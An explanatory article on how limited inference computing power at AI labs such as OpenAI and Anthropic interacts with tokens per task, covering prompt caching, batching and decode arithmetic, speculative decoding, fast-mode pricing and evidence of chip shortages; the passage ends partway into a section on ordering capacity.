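# Limited computing power at AI labs, and whether models that finish tasks faster raise token throughput

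## How a lab serves a model and what it needs computing power for

AI labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, train large language models and then run them for customers. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. It requires specialized chips that are expensive and slow to build, and during 2026 the labs often had too few chips to answer all the requests for their best models.

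Suppose a lab's chips are already working at their limit, so customers who want more have to wait or run into a cap. The lab then releases a model that solves the same problems as the old one with half as much text per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. The total amount of text the lab serves in a day might fall, since each job now takes less, or it could stay the same. Many people expect it to rise, reasoning that shorter jobs free up chips and free chips attract more use. The outcome depends on how the chips process text and on what "serving more" means.

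### Tokens

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so comparisons between them are a little rough. Input tokens are everything that goes into the model with a request, including the question, the instructions, any files and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model generates.

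Much of a model's output never reaches the user. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI, for example, hides that text and offers at most a summary. According to its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, the hidden reasoning takes a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and OpenAI bills it as output. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the user sees about one token in seven. Reasoning's share of the output varies considerably. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), it is 46–68% for Gemma and 29–41% for Qwen, both open models. Much of the rest is commands for other software.

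When a lab's chips are running at full capacity, the relevant count is tokens per task, meaning everything the model reads and writes to finish one job, including hidden reasoning and failed attempts. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to compare models on the total tokens and cost of completing a task, since a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them.

### One request, from arrival to answer

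A coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it use tools to open files, run commands and edit code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. When a developer asks it to repair a failing test, for example, the program combines the instructions, the list of tools and the developer's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool, say to run the test. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives the developer a final answer.

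The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to resend the entire conversation each time, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. By the tenth step, the model is processing the original message for the tenth time, along with every file it has opened and every result it has received. The prompt grows with each step, and when it nears the limit of what the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

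Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, measured how much more a model reads than it writes. They logged their own daily use of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covering 43 developers and about 4,300 sessions over roughly eight months. On average, a request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Dividing the totals in their log by the number of requests gives about 1.4 million tokens read per request and fewer than 5,000 written. A few very long requests pull these averages up, and the typical request is much smaller. The developers are researchers who build computer systems, so their usage may not be typical. But Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, found the same pattern in ten weeks of one engineer's work, where 94.8%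 of the tokens were rereads of stored context, about 260 for every token written.

In the data center, each call to the model goes through two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the new input at once and save an intermediate result for every token. These results form the key-value (KV) cache, a record of the text so far in a form the model can refer back to. During decode, the chips produce the output one token at a time and read the whole cache again for each new token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains in detail.

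When the error message from the failing test comes in, the chips prefill its few hundred tokens all at once. They then decode a command of perhaps 200 tokens, going over the record of about 119,000 earlier tokens for each one. The command goes back to the developer's machine, which runs it while the record sits in storage at the data center.

If the record is still there when the result arrives, the chips need to prefill only the new text. This reuse is called prompt caching, and it covered 95.7% of input tokens in the log of Zhu and colleagues. Most of the misses came after a human pause. While the developer reads the answer and thinks, the provider clears the record to make room for others, so the chips have to prefill the whole history again when the next message arrives. These misses accounted for 3.8 times as many prefilled tokens as new text did.

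A cache hit still uses energy. For a typical request with about 153,000 cached tokens, Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that looking back over the record takes 3.7 watt-hours of chip energy, and that processing the same tokens afresh would add another 9.3. They did not measure energy use on Anthropic's machines, and nobody has checked their energy model on contexts nearly this long, so the figures are a rough guide at best. The records also take up memory. Tiwari, Peter and colleagues (2026) point out in *CacheWise* that long records leave room for fewer requests on the same chips, which is one limit on how many tokens a lab can produce.

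### Other uses for the same chips

The chips that helped repair the test could have done other work in that minute. Labs also need computing power to train their next model and to run the many experiments that come before it. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, told investors in 2026 that it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data center while renting out capacity there and at its older Colossus site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half to serve customers.

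Shifting chips from one use to another takes some work. Anthropic runs on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent years building the software that decides which jobs run where. Still, the split between inference and research is partly the lab's choice. The "fleet" here is all the chips a lab uses for inference at a given time, owned or rented, and it is full when it cannot meet all demand at current prices and limits. A fleet may therefore be full partly because the lab is using other chips for research.

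A lab cannot easily get more chips the week a model turns out to be popular. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest, mostly under contracts they sign well in advance. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed commitments of $542–567 billion for future computing and infrastructure. Forlini gives start dates from 2026 to 2031, and some of the contracts last 20 years. An amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

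The terms are this long partly because somebody has to pay for the hardware up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips, to be repaid with the payments from a five-year lease Anthropic agreed to. Some capacity arrives faster. The SpaceX chips began coming online in the same month the two companies signed, and either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

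Mostly, though, the size of the fleet on a given day reflects a much earlier forecast. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Deni Ellis Béchard interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, says a lab wants to build exactly as much as it needs but has no way of knowing how much that will be. Guessing too high is expensive, because the payments are due whether or not the customers come. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. A model that needs half the tokens therefore doesn't immediately change the lab's stock of chips or most of its bill for them.

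### How labs sell access

Software companies and other heavy users mostly buy access through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model, and they pay by the token. The product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, a step with the median lengths that Zhu and colleagues recorded costs about 4 cents. More than half of that is for tokens read from the cache, even though each costs one fortieth as much as a fresh input token.

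Customers can also pay more for faster responses, or less if they can wait. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Its rate card for the 5.1 models lists Mythos 5.1 at half price for batch processing.

Individuals more often pay a flat monthly subscription. Flat fees suited earlier internet services because a heavy user cost the company hardly more than a light one. Heim told Scientific American that with AI, someone who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so the plans need usage limits. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users found they were exhausting a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours.

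If a model uses half as many tokens per task, an API customer pays half as much for each task at the same price per token. A subscriber pays the same fee but can run twice as many tasks within the allowance, if the limits track tokens.

### Speed, tokens and tasks

People use "throughput" for at least three different quantities, and the argument about faster models tends to slide from one to another.

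Per-user speed is the number of output tokens one user receives per second. Anthropic sells higher per-user speed through its fast mode. In spot checks from May 2026, Epoch AI found speeds of about 30 to 60 tokens per second for the leading models of the time.

Token throughput is the number of tokens the whole fleet processes per second. It can rise while per-user speed falls, because chips handle many requests together, and adding a request to the group can raise the total while slowing every request in it. Any throughput figure needs a note on which tokens it counts. Google has said it serves 1.2 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI takes that to include both input and output, and calculates that at eight input tokens per output token, about 130 million of them would be output. The ratio is far higher for coding agents, at almost 300 input tokens per output token in Zhu and colleagues'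 log.

Task throughput is the number of tasks the whole fleet completes per unit of time. It is probably closest to what customers care about and the hardest to measure from outside the lab, because tasks range from a question about the weather to a week of programming.

Completion time, from handing over a task to getting the result, is a separate measure. Tiwari and colleagues argue that for coding agents it is a better measure than the delay on any single call to the model. It depends only partly on per-user speed. The average request in the log of Zhu and colleagues took 4.3 minutes, and about 60% of the response time went to running tools, so doubling the model's speed would have cut the total by only about a fifth. A model can also finish sooner by taking fewer steps at the same speed, which reduces tokens per task but leaves per-user speed unchanged.

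Over any long period, token throughput equals task throughput multiplied by tokens per task. A fleet that processes 100 million tokens per second, on tasks that take a million tokens each, completes 100 tasks per second. If the new model needs only 500,000 tokens per task, the lab might complete 200 tasks per second and process as many tokens as before, or it might complete the same 100 tasks and process half as many tokens. The equation holds in both cases and in every case in between, so it doesn't determine which will happen.

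## What sets the number of tokens a fleet can produce

The 100 million tokens per second in that example was a made-up figure, and a real fleet has no single rate. The same chips can produce about forty times as many output tokens when prompts are short as when they are very long. A lab also has to choose between producing tokens quickly for a few users and cheaply for many.

Both effects come from the way chips run a model. A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and processing a token means multiplying by them. The chips must fetch the parameters from memory and do the arithmetic. They can do both at once, so the slower job determines how long processing takes. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's inference capacity uses this simplification, counting only the longer of the computing time and the data-moving time for each stage.

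During prefill, the arithmetic takes far longer than fetching the model's parameters from memory, because the chips fetch each parameter once and apply it to thousands of input tokens. During decode, the fetching takes longer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so a request gives the chips only one token to work on at a time. With a single user, the chips would fetch the model from memory, use each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, and then fetch it all again for the next token, leaving the arithmetic units idle nearly the whole time.

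Labs use batching so that the chips don't have to fetch the model separately for each request. If 500 people are waiting for their next token, the chips can fetch the model once and move all 500 requests forward by one token. The number of requests that a set of chips handles together is the batch size. Batching doesn't reduce the reading needed for each user's conversation, though, because every request has its own KV cache, which the chips have to read separately.

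### One rack, step by step

Epoch AI does this calculation for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot whose parameters anyone can download, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them to process each token. At half a byte per parameter, the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory. In theory, the rack can do 720 quadrillion operations per second at this precision and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Let *B* be the batch size.

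Prefill comes first. Each token requires two operations for each of the 32 billion active parameters, or 64 billion operations. The whole prompt requires 512 trillion, which takes the rack 0.7 milliseconds. The model also relates each token to the ones before it, a step called attention, which brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. A batch of *B* requests therefore needs about *B* milliseconds of computing. Moving data hardly matters here, since reading the model once takes 0.9 milliseconds and saving a request's 280-megabyte KV cache takes about 0.0005 milliseconds.

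In decode, reading the model still takes 0.868 milliseconds, but it has to be done for every output token. For 1,000 tokens, that takes 868 milliseconds, however many requests share it. Each request's cache averages about 265 megabytes over the answer, and reading it a thousand times adds roughly 0.5 milliseconds per request. Moving the data for *B* requests therefore takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The computing takes much less time. Epoch AI puts it at 0.3*B* milliseconds in one place and 0.5*B* in another, and the calculations below use the higher figure.

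A rack that did these stages one after the other would waste its memory bandwidth during prefill and its arithmetic units during decode. Providers therefore cut the next batch's prefill into chunks and run them while the current batch is decoding, a technique called chunked prefill. The whole cycle then takes as long as all the computing or all the data-moving, whichever is longer:

cycle time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

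The 1.5 is the 1 from prefill plus the 0.5 from decode, and the 869 is the 868 plus the 0.9 for reading the model during prefill. The two sides are equal at *B* = 869. (The same number turns up twice only because 1.5 and 0.5 happen to differ by exactly 1.) Dividing the tokens written by the cycle time gives the rack's output:

| Batch size | Cycle time | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
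|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 380 |

Raising the batch from one request to 100 multiplies the rack's output by almost 95 and slows each user by about 5%. A rack with few requests is therefore very inefficient, and it can take on more with almost no slowdown until the batch nears 869 requests. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully occupied, so doubling the batch halves each user's speed and adds nothing to total output.

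### Guessing ahead, and what real racks achieve

The formula leaves out speculative decoding, which Epoch AI thinks most large providers use. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Checking is faster than writing the tokens one at a time because the large model can process the guesses together, as it does with a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with a token of its own.

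The large model checks guesses by a rule that keeps the quality of the text the same, described in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), another Epoch AI publication. Suppose the draft model gave its guess probability *q* and the large model gives the same token probability *p*. The large model accepts the guess with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text the large model would have written alone. For pairs of Llama models, Meta's open series, Erdil found that 70–90% of guesses are accepted. At 80%, four guesses yield about three tokens per pass of the large model.

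The chips then read the model and the caches once for every three tokens instead of once per token. If the data-moving time for decode in the formula falls to a third, the crossover drops from 869 requests to about 220. The peak stays the same, because computing sets it and speculative decoding saves no computing. It adds some, for the guesses that fail. So the technique always helps users who want speed, but it raises a rack's total output only when memory limits that output. Epoch AI estimates the overall gain at 1.6 to 2 times, rather than three, because prefill gets no benefit.

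All of this assumes perfect hardware. To correct for that, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs from a collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and each step lost another 5 milliseconds to things like communication between chips.

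The corrections greatly reduce the speeds in the table's last column. At 30% of rated speed, reading the model takes 2.9 milliseconds. With the fixed delay added, even a lone request would wait about 8 milliseconds per step and get roughly 125 tokens per second without speculative decoding, about a ninth of the 1,150 in the table. Peak output falls less. A more detailed version of the calculation, which includes speculative decoding, gives a peak of 610,000 tokens per second in one part of the article and 640,000 in another. The calibrated figure is about 400,000, close to 65% of the higher number.

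The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation. Before the correction, the theoretical model overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest benchmark system was also much smaller than a full rack. Real racks could plausibly fall well short of the figure, or a lab with good engineers could beat it.

### Why long prompts cost so much

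Epoch AI then scales the estimate up to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These make up about 48,000 racks and some 40% of the world's AI computing power. The GB300 does arithmetic half as fast again as the GB200. With every rack serving Kimi K2.6 and every request getting 1,000 tokens back, the total depends heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
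|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

The middle column is Epoch AI's, and the last column adds the input tokens that come with each output token. Output falls to a fortieth, but the total amount of text processed falls only to about a third. As prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the chips process nearly as much text as before, but more of it is input for each output token. From 25,000 to 128,000 tokens, the total falls too, because the computing that attention needs grows with the square of the prompt's length and each token therefore takes more computing to process. A drop in a fleet's output tokens might therefore reflect a change in the work, with the chips as busy as before.

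Longer prompts also use up the rack's computing time at smaller batch sizes. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI estimates that this happens at 130 requests, down from 869.

The lowest row is probably too pessimistic for coding agents, even though Epoch AI chose long prompts partly to represent them. The calculation treats every request as a single exchange, with the chips prefilling the entire prompt. Coding agents get nearly all of their input from the prompt cache, so the chips skip most of the prefill and their main work is rereading the long record for every token.

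The chips may also have to read a lot of KV cache for each token, and a bigger batch doesn't reduce that amount. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters. Its KV cache takes up about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens fills 36 gigabytes, and without speculative decoding the chips read all of it for each token they write. The parameters take up 244 gigabytes, but the chips read them once for the whole batch. With more than about seven such conversations in the batch, the caches account for most of the reading. If H100s, an older Nvidia chip, rent for $2 per hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

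Model designers can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, another Chinese open model, stores a compressed version of about 60 kilobytes per token, so Erdil expects it to be about six times cheaper to run than Mistral's model at long contexts if speed doesn't matter. Kimi uses the same kind of compression and stores about 35 kilobytes per token. This compression makes the attention step in decode need three or four times as much computing, which is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck.

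The labs' prices only loosely reflect the cost of long prompts. According to its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. Anthropic charges the same fast-mode rate per token up to 1 million tokens of context.

### Speed against cost

When a lab runs smaller batches, each user gets tokens faster, but the lab's chips produce fewer tokens in total. Erdil's paper calculates how much the extra speed adds to the cost per token. For a given model and chip, it finds the cheapest setup at each speed by varying the number of chips that run the model together and the number of requests in the batch. These setups form a frontier, along which a provider can increase speed only by paying more per token.

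DeepSeek-V3 on H100s shows how expensive the last gains in speed are. One setup on its frontier uses 54 chips to serve 247 requests at once, giving each user 116 tokens per second at $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest possible setup uses 14 chips to serve a single user at 215 tokens per second. The paper gives no price for that setup, but 14 chips rent for $28 an hour and produce 774,000 tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost about $36. The user gets not quite twice the speed for about 33 times the price. No ordinary service would run at that end of the frontier.

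It may seem that a lab could just add chips. Splitting the model over twice as many of them halves the amount each one has to read. But the chips need to combine their partial results several times in each of the model's layers, and every exchange takes some microseconds however little data it carries. In Erdil's simplest version, the time per token has two parts:

time per token = time for the chips to communicate + time to read the model

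The first part of the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, and the second shrinks in proportion to that number, so past some point adding chips makes the model slower. The simple version of this calculation estimates that Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens per second. Because of these delays, doubling the speed of the memory cuts the time per token by at most about 20% when prompts are short.

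Speculative decoding greatly improves the trade-off between speed and cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates that it raises speed from 35 to 71 tokens per second and cost from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens. A provider without it would have trouble competing on either speed or price.

A provider's position on the frontier depends on how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil finds that 2024 prices fit the assumption that a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. I doubt this holds for jobs that run overnight.

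 Labs deal with such differences between customers by selling the same model at several speeds.

### Fast modes

The price list for developers, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, offers GPT-6.2 Astra at these rates per million tokens:

| Processing | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | $4 | $20 |
| Standard | $8 | $40 |
| Fast | $16 | $80 |
| Ultrafast, through February 2027 | $24 | $120 |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | $48 | $240 |

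OpenAI advertises speeds up to 2.5 times the standard for its *Fast mode*. The price and speedup match those of Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says its version runs the same model, with no change in quality, in a configuration that prioritizes speed over cost efficiency. Anthropic doesn't disclose the configuration, but smaller batches are the most likely explanation.

If so, a fast token takes up more of the fleet than a standard one, and a lab that moves busy chips to fast mode raises per-user speed but lowers its token throughput. That probably explains why both labs limit access to it. When a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may handle some fast requests at standard speed and charge the standard price. It advises customers already sending a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic sets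 separate usage limits for fast mode and also returns customers to standard speed when they reach them.

Switching speeds mid-conversation is expensive because Anthropic keeps a separate cache for each. A developer whose conversation has reached 119,000 tokens, the median history in the coding log, pays about $1.90 to reprocess it in fast mode. Reading the same history from the standard cache costs about 2.4 cents.

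These prices are a poor guide to what speed costs the labs. When Anthropic introduced fast mode on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, customers paid six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI's *Speed* describes an earlier fast mode in Codex that used up credits 2.5 times as fast for a 1.5-fold gain on GPT-5.5. The surcharge has fallen a lot since. Better chips and better draft models could explain this, but so could competition.

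Different hardware can also move the frontier. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 output tokens per second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. Erdil saw a smaller speedup with Groq, whose service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips. Groq's chips read memory at up to 80 terabytes per second, compared with 3.3 for Nvidia's H100, but each chip holds only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs a great many of them.

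OpenAI discounts work that can wait. Batch processing is half price, and for some models, background requests are 30% off if they can wait up to two hours and 40% off if they can wait eight. The discounts are probably offered because a lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and work that can wait lets it use them in quieter hours. Larger batches can't be the whole reason, since a rack past its crossover gains nothing from more requests.

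### How the size of a model affects its cost

Kimi has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The number of active parameters determines how much computing a token needs, while the total determines how much memory the model takes up and how much data the chips have to read.

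With one user, the chips can skip reading the experts that the current token doesn't need. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all of them. By Erdil's formula, if each token has a 1 in 32 chance of needing a particular expert, a batch of 32 requests needs about 64% of the experts and a batch of 100 needs about 96%.

Suppose Kimi in the rack example had twice as many parameters, 2 trillion, but still used 32 billion per token. Reading the model would take twice as long, so the rack would need about 1,740 requests to reach its peak, and each user would get tokens half as fast at that point. The peak would stay at 667,000 tokens per second. If instead the active parameters doubled and the total stayed the same, computing time would rise from 1.5 to about 2.3 milliseconds per request, and the peak would fall to around 435,000 tokens per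 second. For a lab with plenty of users, extra total parameters mainly slow responses and take up memory, while extra active parameters directly reduce the number of tokens it can sell.

Erdil's results for actual models fit this. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Llama 3.1 405B is smaller but dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. In the setups Erdil considers most efficient, DeepSeek-V3 runs at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens, and the Llama model runs at 61 tokens per second for $1.31. Among dense models, top speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Google's PaLM models followed this pattern closely, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

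Linking more chips lets a lab run a large model at a reasonable speed without giving up throughput, because the chips read the model in parallel, each taking a share. Suppose a lab split the 72-chip rack into nine separate groups of eight. Each group would need its own copy of Kimi, so the copies would fill 4.5 of the rack's 13.4 terabytes instead of 0.5, leaving less room for caches. Each group would also take nine times as long to read the model. In the idealized formula, the nine groups together could still write 667,000 tokens per second, but they would need about 7,800 requests between them, and each user would get 85 tokens per second instead of 770.

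This works only if the links between chips are fast. In the H100 systems that Erdil modeled, a chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from the others in its group of eight, but only 50 from chips outside it. If a model is too big for one group, some of its traffic has to use the slower connection, which delays every token.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI has made a guess about an older model, GPT-5.5, based on its price per output token, which was 7.5 times that of Kimi K2.6. If half of OpenAI's price was gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) and Moonshot sold Kimi at close to cost, GPT-5.5 would still have cost nearly four times as much to serve. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.5 was probably much larger than Kimi. By that reasoning,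 the same racks running a leading lab's best model would produce far fewer tokens than the 20 billion per second in the estimate.

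## Whether computing power is what holds the labs back

A lab is compute-constrained when its chips are fully used at its current prices and usage limits, so some demand goes unmet. One test is whether the lab would do more work for customers, without cutting its prices, if it got extra chips overnight. By this test, a lab that has tightened its usage limits until the remaining demand fits is also constrained, because it would use the new chips to loosen those limits.

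A lab may complain about computing power because chips are expensive, even if it isn't constrained in this sense. Such a lab spends much of its revenue on chips but already serves every customer, so extra chips would stand idle.

Computing power may also run short for only part of the day. Suppose a fleet can complete 100 tasks per second, and customers want 120 during four busy hours and 60 during the other twenty. Average demand is 70, which is below capacity, but some customers have to wait during the four busy hours. More chips would help only during those hours, and persuading some customers to run their jobs at night would help as much.

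A lab may have enough chips to serve its customers but too few for its researchers. Extra chips would then go into experiments and training, and customers would notice no change until the next model came out.

### Customers and accounts

The most direct evidence is that customers run into limits. In a November 2026 survey of companies by the research firm Futurum, cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of those using Claude had seen work delayed or stopped in the past month because they hit a rate limit, reached a capacity cap or used up their plan. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

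The survey groups several kinds of limit together. A lab with idle chips could still set a plan allowance just to move heavy users to a more expensive plan. The difference between the labs is harder to explain by pricing, since all three sell similar plans. Claude's customers may use it more heavily, especially for programming, but that would also put more load on Anthropic's chips.

Anthropic's purchases also suggest a shortage, since a company with spare chips wouldn't pay a premium for more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's revised prospectus, quotes a passage on the short-term computing power Anthropic buys when demand is high. According to the prospectus, this capacity costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion worth, about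 half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure.

In the accounts for the same quarter, spending on computing rose 77% from the previous quarter, but revenue rose only 47%. If chips had been the only limit on sales, the two should have risen more or less together. The high price of short-term chips explains part of the difference, and some of the new capacity may have gone to research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown mostly on the models. Users disliked several Opus releases in a row, OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and some observers think usage dips in the summer anyway. A shortage of chips and dissatisfaction with the models could both be holding back sales, since some customers can hit limits at busy hours while others leave for a competitor.

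### Supply and demand worldwide

Epoch AI has compared the growth of the world's inference capacity with the growth in token use. The capacity figures are fairly reliable. The total arithmetic speed of installed chips is growing about 3.4-fold a year, and their total memory speed about 4.1-fold. The slower of the two sets the limit in the long run, so Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length.

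Demand is harder to observe, so Epoch AI uses two counts as stand-ins: the tokens Google processes and the tokens all providers process, as estimated by the newsletter Exponential View. Both have been growing about tenfold a year. If the trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year.

I would not take that factor literally, because both counts measure tokens served, which can't exceed what providers' chips can produce. If tokens served grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, the rest must have come from using idle chips, smaller models or better software. Epoch AI acknowledges that efficiency has arguably made the growth possible. So the tenfold figure partly reflects how much more providers got out of their chips. It also leaves out customers they turned away, so true demand would be higher.

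Falling prices also make it hard to tell how demand would grow at a fixed price. GPT-4o was four to six times cheaper at launch than GPT-4 had been, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost half as much as Claude 2. Some of the extra use is a response to those cuts. Google's count also includes the summaries above its search results, which appear whether or not users want them.

In absolute terms, the same estimates show no obvious shortage. Exponential View's total is about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second. If all the GB200 and GB300 racks ran Kimi K2.6 and none were used for research, they could in theory process 65 to 180 billion input and output tokens per second. If half were used for research and the rest ran a model that needs four times as much computing power per token, the range would fall to about 8 to 23 billion. Counting older chips and other makers' chips would raise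 it, since these racks make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the world as a whole was short of chips in the spring of 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens programmers alone might use. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. In a 2025 survey, around 47% of developers used AI daily. If that share of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The racks could supply about 6 billion per second with prompts of 25,000 tokens, but only 0.5 billion with prompts of 128,000.

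So the top of the range is eight times what the racks could supply with very long prompts, and the bottom is well within their capacity. The top is also probably too high, because it counts a spending cap as actual spending, converts that amount to tokens at the price of a cheap model, and assumes that each of 14 million engineers has the budget of an engineer at a very rich company.

### What it costs to rent a chip

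Rental prices offer a check that doesn't depend on counting tokens. If more people want chips than there are chips to rent, the rent should go up, and it did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the increase at about 30% between January and May. In September the cloud company Nebius announced another round of increases, as the Chinese business outlet TMTPost (2026) reported. The new on-demand prices, per chip per hour, took effect on October 1:

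| Nvidia chip | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

The H100 row is probably the most informative. The chip dates from 2022, and rents on old chips normally fall as better ones arrive. Its rising rent suggests that customers who can't get the newest chips are settling for whatever is available.

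The level of rental prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. An index of transactions with specialized cloud companies gave $2.74, and the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. Newer chips were still expensive at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 after that week's changes.

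AI labs don't fully explain the price increases. Nebius raised its price for ordinary processors by 25% and for the memory that goes with them by 41%, more than for any of the AI chips. Higher hardware costs could account for some of that, and so could agents, since the tools they call run on ordinary processors.

A high rental price also means that chips are available to someone willing to pay it. A small company can therefore get chips during a shortage by paying more, but a lab that needs several hundred thousand chips in one place can't simply rent them at a listed price.

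### Ordering before the customers arrive

In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive explained how the company decides how much computing power to order. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so a lab has to choose its 2027 capacity long before it knows its 2027 sales. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years, to an annual rate of $9–10 billion at the end of 2025.

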